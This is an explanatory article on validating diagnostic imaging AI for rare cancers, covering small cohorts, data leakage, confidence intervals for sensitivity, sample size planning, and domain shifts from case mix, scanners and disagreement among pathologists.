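# Validating diagnostic AI for rare diseases: small cohorts, varied cases, multicentre data and external testing

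## Rare cancers and how diagnostic imaging models are built and tested

A diagnostic imaging model is a computer program that takes a medical image, such as a CT scan or a digitised slice of tumour tissue, and identifies the disease the patient probably has or marks the boundaries of a tumour. Most current models are neural networks trained on many images whose diagnosis doctors already know. Hospitals can supply thousands of these images for common diseases but far fewer for rare ones, and images from patients with the same rare disease may look quite different from one another. Much of the research on models for rare diseases concerns cancers, because cancer patients usually have both scans and biopsies, which provide an image and a confirmed diagnosis for the same person.

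### What counts as rare

Laws on medicines set the official limits on how common a rare disease can be. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 141/2000* (2000), a drug for a life-threatening or chronically debilitating disease can earn special incentives if the disease affects no more than five in 10,000 people in the Union. The regulation that will replace it appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from the European paediatric research network EPTRI. The draft kept the limit of five in 10,000, according to *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, by the law firm CMS. In the United States, the drug regulator, the FDA, uses the Orphan Drug Act's limit of fewer than 200,000 people in the country, or about six in 10,000 at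 today's population. The FDA estimates that more than 10,000 rare diseases affect over 30 million Americans.

Both limits are based on prevalence, the number of people living with a disease at a given time. Cancer researchers prefer incidence, the number of new cases in a year. Myat, Thein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Early-Phase Drug Development in Rare Cancers* that they do so because prevalence can make a seldom-diagnosed cancer with long survival look common and a common cancer that kills quickly look rare. For example, two cancers might each bring four new cases per 100,000 people a year. If patients live one year on average with the faster cancer and twenty with the slower, about four and 80 people per 100,000 will be living with them at any moment. The slower cancer would then exceed the EU limit for a rare disease, although doctors diagnose both equally often.

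A cancer is usually considered rare if it has fewer than six new cases per 100,000 people a year, a limit that comes from the European research project RARECARE. In the project's follow-up, Gatta, Capocaccia and colleagues (2017), in *Burden and centralised treatment in Europe of rare tumours*, used data from 94 cancer registries to estimate incidence and survival for 198 rare cancers. These made up 24% of all cancers diagnosed in the EU in 2000–07, or about 650,000 diagnoses a year. Using the same limit, the American Cancer Society's *ACS Study Finds Individuals With Rare Cancers in the U.S. Present Distinct* (2025) puts the US share at 23.4% for 2015–2022.

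The worldwide figure is a little higher, at 26.7% of new cases in 2022, according to *Global Burden of Rare Cancers* (Elmadani, Klara and colleagues, 2025). However, that study grouped cancers by organ, while Gatta and colleagues used much finer tumour types, and it applied the rarity limit to world averages. Its list therefore includes bladder cancer, even though the rate in Europe is about 12 per 100,000.

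Roughly one cancer in four is rare, but case numbers vary widely between rare cancers, and any single type may have very few. Gatta and colleagues estimated that the 28 EU countries had some 23,400 new squamous cell carcinomas of the larynx in 2013, compared with 14 new intestinal-type adenocarcinomas of the nasal cavity and sinuses.

Researchers widely accept the limit of six per 100,000, but it has no standing in EU law, as Kostadinov, Iskrov and colleagues (2025) note in *An Evaluation of Rare Cancer Policies in Europe*. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary entry *rare cancer* sets the limit at 15 per 100,000, which makes most types of cancer rare. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used a rare-disease limit of 10 per 100,000 in their study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Glioblastoma, at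 three per 100,000, is rare under all three limits, but a tumour with eight new cases per 100,000 would be rare only under the two higher ones.

Common diseases can also have rare forms. Men account for only about 0.5 to 1% of breast cancers, and several uncommon tissue types occur among women. Alshreef (2026), in *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, warns that a model trained on the common type of breast cancer will not necessarily work on these.

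### One scan, from image to finding

Suppose a patient has a mass in the stomach wall, and the doctors want to know whether it is a gastrointestinal stromal tumour (GIST), a rare cancer, or a benign growth. The patient has a CT scan, which produces a stack of cross-sections. Each cross-section is a grid of numbers measuring how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays.

Software then puts the scan into a standard form. It resamples the scan so that neighbouring points are always the same distance apart, caps extreme values, and often crops the image to the area around the mass. This step is important because hospitals use different scanners and settings. In the glioblastoma study, every hospital prepared its MRI scans in the same way before training began.

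The network passes the prepared numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The multipliers in those layers, called weights, store what the model has learned, and there are often millions of them. The last layer produces a single number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that GIST is more likely. The developers pick a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the program reports GIST for any scan that scores above it.

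Tissue slides need a few extra steps because a scanned slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for a network to process at once. Software cuts the image into thousands of small tiles, the network processes each one, and a further step combines the results into one score for the patient.

Segmentation models outline a tumour instead of naming a disease, by classifying each point in the image as tumour or not. The model of Pati and colleagues marks three overlapping regions of a glioblastoma on MRI: the part that lights up with contrast dye, the core that surgeons aim to remove, and the full extent used to guide radiotherapy, which includes the surrounding swollen or infiltrated tissue.

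Researchers judge a model's output against a reference standard, which is the diagnosis or outline they treat as correct. For the stomach mass, it would be the report of a pathologist who examined the tissue under a microscope. For a segmentation model, it is usually an outline that an expert drew by hand.

The reference standard is a human judgement and can be wrong. Pati and colleagues cite variability of 20% when the same expert outlines a glioblastoma twice and 28% between experts. They also traced unusually low scores at one of their 71 hospitals to faulty outlines. A model's score therefore measures agreement with particular experts, and once the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, a further gain means little. Alshreef also points out that definitions of some rare breast cancer types vary between studies, so two datasets may use the same label for different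 tumours.

### Training, tuning and test sets

Researchers divide their patients into three groups before building a model. The model learns from one of these, the training set. For each training image, the software compares the model's output with the reference standard and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole set many times.

Developers use the tuning set to make choices that the training procedure does not make by itself, such as how long to train, how large a network to use, where to put the threshold and which of several candidate models to keep. They try the options and keep what scores best on the tuning cases. Because they selected the model for doing well on those patients, that score makes the model look better than it is. They therefore need a test set, a group of patients that played no part in training or tuning and that they should ideally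 use only once, at the end.

Data have to be split into training and test sets by patient, never by image. If slides of the same tumour end up in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the patient. This is called leakage, and it can be subtle. If a team measures 1,000 features on all its patients and keeps the 20 that best separate the diseases before splitting the patients into groups, the test patients have already influenced the model. Alshreef therefore asks researchers to do all preparation and feature selection inside the training loop.

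Teams with very few patients often cannot spare a fixed test set. They may instead use cross-validation, in which they divide the patients into, say, five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing once. Every patient then contributes to both training and testing, but all of them still come from the same collection.

The word "validation" causes confusion because computer scientists often use it to mean tuning, while doctors usually mean the final test. Some articles use both senses. Alshreef writes of "training, validation and test sets", where validation means tuning, and also of "external validation", which is a test on patients from elsewhere. Pati and colleagues held back 20% of each hospital's cases as "local validation data" and used the scores on them to choose among versions of the model, so those cases worked as a tuning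 set. They then tested the model on unseen cases from six hospitals that had taken no part in training. To interpret a phrase such as "validated on 200 patients", a reader has to find out whether those patients were used for tuning or testing.

### Measures of performance

Four measures are used often. The examples in the table are based on a hypothetical test set of 50 patients with a stomach mass, of whom 20 have GIST and 30 have something else.

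| Measure | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | The model flags 18 of the 20 GIST patients: 18/20 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | The share of patients without the disease whom the model clears | The model clears 24 of the other 30: 24/30 = 0.80 |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | The chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it | Of the 20 × 30 = 600 possible pairs, the GIST patient scores higher in 540: 540/600 = 0.90 |
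| Dice score | Twice the overlap of two outlines, divided by the sum of their sizes | The model marks 80 points, the expert 120, and they share 75: 2 × 75/(80 + 120) = 0.75 |

A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on the score threshold above which it flags a tumour. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the model scores every scan with a tumour above every scan without one.

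Because the AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients, it can stay the same even when a model stops working in practice. Suppose every patient's score at another hospital were half what it would have been at the original one. The ranking, and so the AUC, would not change, but with the threshold still at 0.5, the program would never report a tumour.

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An error of a given thickness along the tumour's edge lowers the score far more for a small tumour than for a large one. The glioblastoma study shows this pattern, with higher scores for the larger tumour regions.

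Overall accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide when a disease is rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients have the tumour, a model that labels every patient tumour-free is 99% accurate but misses all 10 cases. Alshreef makes the same point about mixed datasets, where good results on common breast cancers can hide failure on rare types, and asks for separate results for each rare type where there are enough cases.

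A model with good sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags if the disease is rare among those tested. The 50 patients in the table might come from a referral centre, a specialist hospital to which others send people with uncommon diseases. The model flags 24 of them, and 18 of those (75%) have GIST. A general hospital might use the same model on a much broader group of patients, where only one in 100 has the tumour. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag nine of the ten patients with GIST in a group of 1,000, along with 198 of the 990 without it. Fewer than one in 20 of the flagged patients would have GIST.

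### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns incidental features of its training cases along with, or instead of, the signs of the disease. It then does well on the patients it learned from and worse on new ones.

A model trained on a small dataset can easily learn patterns that arose by chance. Suppose researchers record 2,000 yes-or-no features for ten patients, five with a tumour and five without, and every feature is as random as a coin toss. Each feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the diagnosis in all ten patients, so on average about two of the 2,000 will match by luck. A model built on those two would classify all ten patients correctly but do no better than guessing on an eleventh. Real projects can come close to this, since software can extract thousands of features from each scan or slide. As Alshreef puts it, models in this position may learn "dataset-specific noise"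 instead of biology that carries over to other patients.

A test set kept separate from training exposes a chance match of this kind, because the match does not hold in new patients. It is much less useful against a pattern that runs through the whole collection. Suppose the referral centre scanned most of its GIST patients on a new machine and most of the others on an old one. The model could learn to tell the machines apart. Test patients from the same centre would show the same pattern, so the test score would also be high, and nobody would notice the problem until the model was used at a hospital with only one scanner.

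It is hard to judge from one small group of patients how well a model will work at another hospital. If a model reaches an AUC of 0.90 on 50 patients at a specialist centre, some of that score may be luck, because 50 patients are few, and some may depend on the centre's scanners, laboratory and range of patients, which will differ at the other hospital.

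## Too few patients to train on and too few to measure with

Data scarcity causes two problems, which often get treated as one. A model trained on few patients tends to perform worse, and repeating the training with other patients would produce a noticeably different model. Testing on few patients gives an uncertain measure of performance, however good the model is. Either problem can occur alone. A hospital might test a model trained on 50,000 scans on the only 12 patients it has with the disease, and the result could be far off. Another group might train a poor model on 30 patients but measure its performance precisely on 3,000.

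*Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* notes that a more complex model does not need a larger test set, because the model learns nothing during a test. A neural network with millions of weights needs far more training cases than a formula with three variables, but both can be tested on the same set. With a rare cancer, training and test cases usually have to come from the same few patients, so each patient kept for testing is one fewer for training.

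### Training on few patients

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026), in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, define "model degradation" as the gap between a model's performance and the performance the same method would reach with unlimited training data, both measured on the patients the model is meant for. They estimate this gap by simulation. They assume a true relation between the features and the disease, generate thousands of models from training sets of a given size, and measure how far each falls short. A team can then look for the smallest training set that gives, for example, a 90% chance of losing less than 0.025 in AUC. The method works for neural networks as well as simple formulas, but it requires a plausible starting model and data on how the features vary between patients. A team working on a little-studied tumour may have neither.

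A single study can measure both training and test uncertainty. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, did this with data on heart attacks, a common condition. They trained a six-variable formula on 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died within 30 days, and tested it on 1,717 others, 95 of whom died. The AUC was 0.78. The usual 95% interval, which allows only for the limited test set, was 0.73 to 0.83. Also allowing for the other formulas that the same method could have produced from 1,231 patients widened the interval to 0.72 to 0.84.

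The two sources of uncertainty add up as variances, which are squared standard deviations:

total variance = variance from training + variance from testing

The standard deviations for the AUC were 0.019 and 0.025, giving a total variance of 0.00036 + 0.00064 = 0.0010, of which training accounted for 36%. Training accounted for only 12% of the variance in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted probabilities are too extreme or too close together.

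A hospital deciding whether to use a finished program mainly needs to know the test uncertainty, because the program is fixed. The training uncertainty matters once the developers retrain the program, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue hospitals should expect. An imaging network is far more flexible than a six-variable formula, so its results may well depend more on which patients it was trained on.

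An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per variable in the training set, where an event is a patient who has the disease. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) traces the rule to a 1996 paper and lists factors the rule ignores, such as how strongly each variable predicts the disease and how far the variables overlap. Most imaging studies also can't meet it. In radiomics, software measures hundreds or thousands of features of a tumour, such as its shape and its texture in the image. With 1,000 candidate features, the rule would require 10,000 patients with the tumour.

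More recent criteria for regression models calculate the minimum number of training patients from the number of variables, the expected performance and the share of patients with the disease. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, applied them to 116 radiomics studies that seven leading radiology journals published in 2023. Only 12 had enough training patients. The median training set had 150 patients, and the median shortfall was 268. The check was lenient because the researchers counted only the features in each final model, not the many others the teams had tried. The criteria also assume ordinary regression, while other machine learning methods typically need more data, according to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*.

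### Leakage through feature selection

Chance matches like those in the coin-toss example also arise with real patients. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, showed this using the survival times of 21 patients with oesophageal cancer. They replaced the image features with 100 columns of random numbers and ran the same kind of analysis as the published studies. About ten of the random columns appeared to predict survival.

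At the usual 5% significance level, only about five columns should look significant by chance. More did because the analysis tried many cut-offs for splitting the patients into a high and a low group on each column, then kept the one that looked best. Chalkidou and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that had tested, on average, 38 hypotheses on 44 patients. Where the researchers could correct for this, no result remained significant.

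A team has to narrow down its features without using the test patients, which is easy to get wrong in cross-validation. Suppose a team divides 100 patients into five parts. In each round, it should set aside 20 patients, rank the features on the other 80, and then train and test the model. If it instead ranks the features once on all 100 before the rounds start, the test patients influence the choice. The five rounds may pick quite different features, which is a warning that the choice is unstable.

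*Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compares the best AUC from selecting features before cross-validation, which is incorrect, with the best AUC from selecting them within it. Across ten public radiomics datasets, the incorrect order always gave a higher AUC, by 0.02 to 0.15. It raised the AUC from 0.62, not much better than guessing, to 0.77 in a set of 183 lung cancer patients with 1,004 features each, and from 0.85 to a perfect 1.00 in a set of 100 prostate cancer cases with 7,105 features. In the dataset closest to a rare cancer, which had 51 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.97. The error tended to be larger in datasets with fewer patients per feature, so studies of rare diseases are especially prone to it.

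Oversampling, like feature selection, can leak test data into training. Rare diseases produce class imbalance, where one group of patients is much smaller than the other, and a model can then reduce its training error mostly by getting the larger group right. Teams commonly respond by using software to copy patients from the smaller group, or create artificial ones resembling them, until the groups are the same size. If a team does this before splitting its data, copies of one patient can land in both the training and test sets. Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, repeated his comparison for this mistake on 15 datasets.

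Oversampling too early had a larger effect than feature selection. According to *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026), it raised the AUC by up to 0.34 and gave values as high as 0.90 on random data, where the correct answer is 0.5. Five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 probably made this mistake. Pozzi and colleagues also list leakage from scaling the features with averages taken over all patients, and from choosing a model's settings on the patients used to score it. Nested cross-validation prevents the latter by choosing the settings in an inner loop that uses only the training patients, then measuring the result in an outer loop on patients the inner loop never used.

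### Testing on few patients

Even without leakage, chance can distort a test result. If a model finds 9 of the 10 tumours in a test set, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity, the share of tumours it would find across all such patients, may be quite different.

If the true sensitivity is p and the test set contains n tumours, the measured value varies from one test set to another with a standard deviation of

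√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95% of test sets, the measured value falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the measured value to get a 95% confidence interval. If a model finds 90 of 100 tumours, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, and the interval is 84% to 96%.

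This simple formula assumes that the measured values follow a bell curve. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that it is unreliable for small samples and for proportions close to 0 or 1. For 9 out of 10, it gives an upper limit of 109%, which is impossible. An exact method uses the binomial probabilities, which are the chances of finding each number of tumours from 0 to 10. The lower limit, just under 56%, is the true sensitivity at which a model would find nine or more of ten tumours only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, 99.7%, is the true sensitivity at which it would find nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

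| Tumours found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval, simple formula | 95% interval, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 71% to 109% | 56% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 84% to 96% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% | 88% to 92% |

A model that finds 9 of 10 tumours might have a true sensitivity close to 100% or only slightly above 50%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients, because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

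A perfect score on a small test set is also weak evidence. If a model misses a share m of all tumours, the chance that it misses none of ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when m is 26%, so a model that finds all ten tumours could still have a miss rate of about one in four. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence would require the model to find 59 tumours out of 59.

Small tests also distort the published record if good results are more likely to be published. Suppose many teams each test a model with a true sensitivity of 80% on ten tumours. About 38% will detect at least nine by luck and can report a sensitivity of 90% or more. If only those teams publish, readers will overestimate the models. With 100 tumours each, fewer than one team in 100 would get a result that high. The radiomics literature contains very few negative results. Pozzi and colleagues cite a sample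 of 149 publications in which only one was negative.

### Waiting for enough cases

Whittle and colleagues generally suggest a 95% interval no wider than 10 percentage points, or 5 on either side of the estimate. The number of cases this takes comes from rearranging the formula for the standard error. For an expected sensitivity of 90%:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.05² ≈ 139

All 139 must be patients with the tumour. If three in every 100,000 people develop it each year, a hospital serving 500,000 people will see about 15 new cases a year and need a little over nine years to collect 139. This assumes that every patient comes to that hospital and has a usable scan and a confirmed diagnosis. If the true sensitivity is 80%, reaching the same precision requires 246 patients and more than 16 years.

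If the hospital also wants to train a model and keeps one patient in five for testing, it will need 695 patients, or 46 years of cases. For the rarest tumours, even pooling cases across Europe yields too few patients. An estimated 14 new cases of intestinal-type adenocarcinoma of the nasal cavity and sinuses occur each year in the 28 EU countries, so collecting 139 patients would take every case for ten years.

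### Accuracy, false alarms and low prevalence

People without the disease are much easier to find, but including many of them can make a test look more convincing than it is. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 test patients have a tumour. A model that finds nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others is 95% accurate, while a far less useful model that calls everyone tumour-free is 99% accurate. A team that tuned its model for accuracy would pick the useless one. The useless model's accuracy also has a narrow confidence interval, 98.2% to 99.5%, because it is calculated from all 1,000 patients, even though only ten had a tumour. Alshreef warns that the AUC can also be unstable when the rare group is very small, and asks researchers to report the number of events alongside it.

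Sensitivity alone is not enough either, since a model that reports a tumour in every patient finds them all. Researchers also have to measure false alarms on people who do not have the disease, because these can far outnumber the correct alarms, as with GIST at the general hospital in the earlier example. The share of flagged patients who really have the disease is called the positive predictive value:

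positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence)/(sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a model has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the prevalence, meaning the share of tested patients who have the disease, is one in 1,000. Of 100,000 patients tested, 100 have the disease, and the model flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 without the disease, which is 4,995 people. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

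For half the alarms to be right at that prevalence, the specificity would have to be about 99.9%. To show that it is this specific, a model would have to raise no false alarms in a test of about 3,200 people without the disease.

Testing patients in the order they arrive would give a realistic mix, but if one patient in 100 has the tumour, a team would need to test about 13,900 patients to find 139 with it. Researchers therefore often use a case-control design, in which they select one group known to have the disease and another known not to. This was the most common design among the 22 external tests of lung cancer models that Arun, Grosheva and colleagues (2025) collected in *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*. Only four of the 22 reported sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot work out how many positive results would be false for most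 of the models, even though lung cancer is common.

A case-control sample can give fair estimates of sensitivity and specificity if the selected patients resemble those the model will meet. But the predictive value calculated from that sample depends on how many cases and controls the researchers chose. With equal numbers of each, the model in the example would appear to be right in 95% of its alarms instead of 2%.

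In *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, the researchers flagged the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk of an asthma attack. In a cohort, 14% of the flagged patients went on to have an attack, compared with 64% in a case-control sample. The models also differed between the two designs, so the sampling may not explain the whole gap.

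Researchers can correct for this by calculating the predictive value from the measured sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence expected in practice, but any imprecision in those measurements carries over into the result. If the model correctly ruled out the disease in 95 of 100 people without it, the exact 95% interval for its specificity is 89% to 98%. At one affected patient in 1,000, the positive predictive value could then be from 0.8% to 5.5%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly.

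### Planning the size of an external test

For years, researchers used a simple rule to choose the sample size for external tests. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn repeatedly from a large dataset. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Others added a minimum of 100 patients without the event. At 15 new cases a year, the hospital in the example would need almost seven years to collect 100 events.

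The rule turned out to be too crude. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, simulated tests of models under many conditions, with 500 repetitions of each. Where half the patients had the event and the model separated them fairly well, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.14 wide with 100 events and 0.09 wide with 200. Reliable estimates of calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risks, often required more than 200 events. Precision also depended on how widely the model's predictions varied between patients, which a rule based only on the number of events does not account for.

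*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for calculating the sample size needed to evaluate a particular model in a particular setting when the outcome is yes or no. A team using them specifies how common it expects the outcome to be, the AUC it expects, how the predicted risks will be spread and how narrow each confidence interval should be. It then calculates a sample size for each of four measures: the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUC and the net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones. The largest of the four is the minimum sample size for the study.

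Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse, which 43% of them did. Estimating the AUC required 347 patients, and estimating the calibration slope required 949, including 408 who got worse. They also simulated 100 tests of the same model with only 100 patients each. Although the model's predictions were correct by design, the observed risk among patients with a predicted risk of 90% ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

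Whittle and colleagues extended the formulas to measures that depend on a threshold, including sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. In the covid-19 example, estimating these measures required fewer patients than estimating the calibration slope, and the researchers expect this to be usual. A set large enough to measure sensitivity may therefore still be too small to check whether about 80% of patients given an 80% probability of disease have it.

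The same formulas can also estimate the precision a team can expect from the patients it already has, which is often more useful for a rare disease because the number of cases is fixed. For the 50 patients with a stomach mass in the earlier example, 20 of them with GIST, and an AUC of 0.90, the standard formula for the AUC gives an interval of 0.81 to 0.99. To narrow this to 0.85 to 0.95, the team would need about 165 patients, 66 of them with GIST.

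All these calculations assume that the test patients are a fair sample of the people the model will be used on. The required sample size also depends on the mix of patients. When Riley and colleagues assumed that predicted risks in the covid-19 example were closer together, estimating the calibration slope required more than 949 patients.

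## How patients, scanners and laboratories differ between cases

A representative sample of one hospital's patients seldom represents another's. The patients may have different forms of a disease, or the same forms in different proportions. Scanners and laboratories at different hospitals produce different images of similar tissue, and doctors may give the same tumour different names. Any such difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on is called a domain shift. Collecting more cases at one hospital narrows the confidence interval around the model's score, but the score still applies only to that hospital.

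### One diagnosis, many tumours

Sarcomas, cancers of soft tissue and bone, make up less than 1% of adult cancers. But in *The Impact of Expert Pathology Review and Molecular Diagnostics*, Kokkali, Boukovinas and colleagues (2024) count about 170 types, including some of intermediate malignancy. A sarcoma dataset therefore contains many diseases, most with very few patients.

*The SALV-Dataset Registry* (Burghout, Weijer and colleagues, 2026) describes 685 salivary gland tumours from 25 years of surgery at Leiden University Medical Center. Only 165 were malignant, and these belonged to 15 types. Three types had more than 20 cases each, and the other 12 had between one and 19. If a team kept a fifth of the malignant cases for testing, it would have 33, including about four acinic cell carcinomas and one secretory carcinoma. Missing one of four acinic cell carcinomas would lower the measured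 sensitivity for that type by 25 percentage points, and the measured sensitivity for secretory carcinoma could only be 0% or 100%.

Patients with the same type of tumour differ in stage, tumour size and age. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a model trained mostly on older patients to outline brain tumours. Younger patients tend to get different kinds of tumour, and their brains differ in size and appearance.

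Inclusion rules narrow the range of cases further. Burghout and colleagues left out biopsies, slides without adequate focus, and squamous cell carcinomas, which in the salivary glands have almost always spread from elsewhere. This makes the dataset cleaner, but a pathologist who uses a model built on it will still receive biopsies and squamous cell carcinomas. Castro and colleagues give a similar example from skin cancer. Doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsy-confirmed diagnoses contains few harmless-looking moles.

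### How case mix moves a score

Suppose a cancer has two subtypes, and a model detects 95% of tumours of subtype A and 70% of subtype B. Its overall sensitivity depends on the case mix, the proportions in which the subtypes occur:

overall sensitivity = share of A × sensitivity for A + share of B × sensitivity for B

At the hospital that developed the model, 80% of the patients have subtype A. At a second hospital, only 45% do.

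- First hospital: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90
- Second hospital: 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.81

The second hospital would measure a drop of nine points, although the model detects each subtype as well as before. Adjusting for the scanner would not help. The developers would have to improve the model on subtype B, probably by finding more cases to train on.

Case mix can also hide a real drop in sensitivity. Suppose a third hospital has older equipment, and the model detects only 92% of subtype A and 65% of subtype B there. If 95% of its patients have subtype A, the overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.91. The model would seem slightly better than at the first hospital, although it is worse on both subtypes.

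Reporting results separately for each subtype solves this problem, since any hospital can put its own proportions into the formula. But a small cohort rarely has enough patients of each subtype for reliable estimates. In a test set of 40 tumours with the first hospital's mix, only eight are subtype B. If the model's true sensitivity for subtype B is 70%, it would find four or fewer of the eight about 19% of the time and all eight about 6% of the time, so a team could easily report 50% and might report 100%. Estimating the sensitivity to within five percentage points would take 323 patients with subtype B, or about 1,600 patients with the cancer.

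### Scanners and stains

Differences in scanners and their settings affect some kinds of image more than others. CT scanners report absorption on a scale calibrated against water and air, while MRI signal strength has no fixed unit and depends heavily on the machine and its settings. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) reports that models trained on images from one scanner performed worse on images from another in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner. The average loss was largest for MRI, moderate for X-rays and minimal for CT. CT variation is a bigger problem for radiomics, because the texture measurements it relies on change with the reconstruction software and the tube current, as *Evaluating consistency of radiomic features derived from CT images* notes.

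Images of tissue slides vary with both the laboratory and the scanner. Technicians usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. Laboratories use different dyes, soaking times and section thicknesses. Scanners differ in their optics, light sources and image compression.

A change of scanner alone can make a model perform much worse. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) used slides of 200 breast cancers from four scanners to train models that find dividing cells. The models' F1 score combines the share of dividing cells that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. It averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, but 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner.

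Researchers can isolate variation in image acquisition by scanning the same slide on several machines. The tissue is then identical, whereas comparing patients from two hospitals mixes differences in equipment with differences in disease, as *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six scanners. They tested how well five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on large, varied image collections and then adapted to a particular task with few labelled cases, could predict whether a tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. Each model's output for a given specimen varied between scanners, with a standard deviation that averaged 32% to 45% of the mean output.

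Differences between scanners may not show up in the AUC. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which rescanning the same slides shifted the models' calibration but left the AUC largely stable. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold could therefore flag different patients after buying a new scanner.

### Experts who label differently

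The reference standard also varies between hospitals. Kokkali and colleagues studied 119 patients in Greece whom a non-specialist pathologist had provisionally diagnosed with sarcoma. A sarcoma specialist changed 37 diagnoses (31%). Molecular tests, which look for characteristic genetic changes, changed the diagnosis in 29 of the 110 cases tested (26%). Two hospitals could therefore give identical tumours different labels in a shared dataset if only one had a specialist and a molecular laboratory.

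Specialists also disagree about diagnoses. Burghout and colleagues had three teams of head and neck pathologists diagnose the salivary tumours independently from the stained slides alone. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The teams then settled the disputed cases together, using further tests where necessary. The final diagnosis differed from the hospital's original one in 43 of the 685 cases (6%), and in 11 of these the tumour moved between categories such as benign and malignant. Some disagreement with older reports is unavoidable because the World Health Organization revises its list of tumour types. A collection that goes back to 1999 contains diagnoses made under several versions of that list unless experts have reviewed it again.

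Shared instructions reduce these differences but may not remove them. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, annotators from several hospitals followed a single protocol to mark the same points on heart CT scans, but some hospitals placed certain points in systematically different positions.

Disagreement between experts can also serve as a benchmark for a model. In *Towards clinical implementation of automated segmentation of vestibular schwannomas*, researchers measured how much tumour volume varied between human outlines of 100 tumours of the hearing and balance nerve, then added a model as another annotator. A model trained at one centre sharply increased the disagreement, especially for smaller tumours, while one trained on data from several centres increased it only slightly.

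### The same differences in symbols

Domain shifts can change how often each kind of image turns up, how common each diagnosis is, and how likely a diagnosis is for a patient with a given image. If X is the image and Y the diagnosis, the corresponding probabilities are P(X), P(Y) and P(Y∣X), where the bar means "given". A diagnostic model estimates P(Y∣X). Bayes' rule connects the three:

P(Y∣X) = P(X∣Y) × P(Y)/P(X)

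Here P(X∣Y) is how often such an image occurs among patients with the diagnosis.

In the earlier example, GIST was rarer at the general hospital than at the referral centre, so P(Y) differed. P(X∣Y) was the same because the tumours looked the same in both places. A model that learned P(Y∣X) at the referral centre would therefore give probabilities that are much too high at the general hospital.

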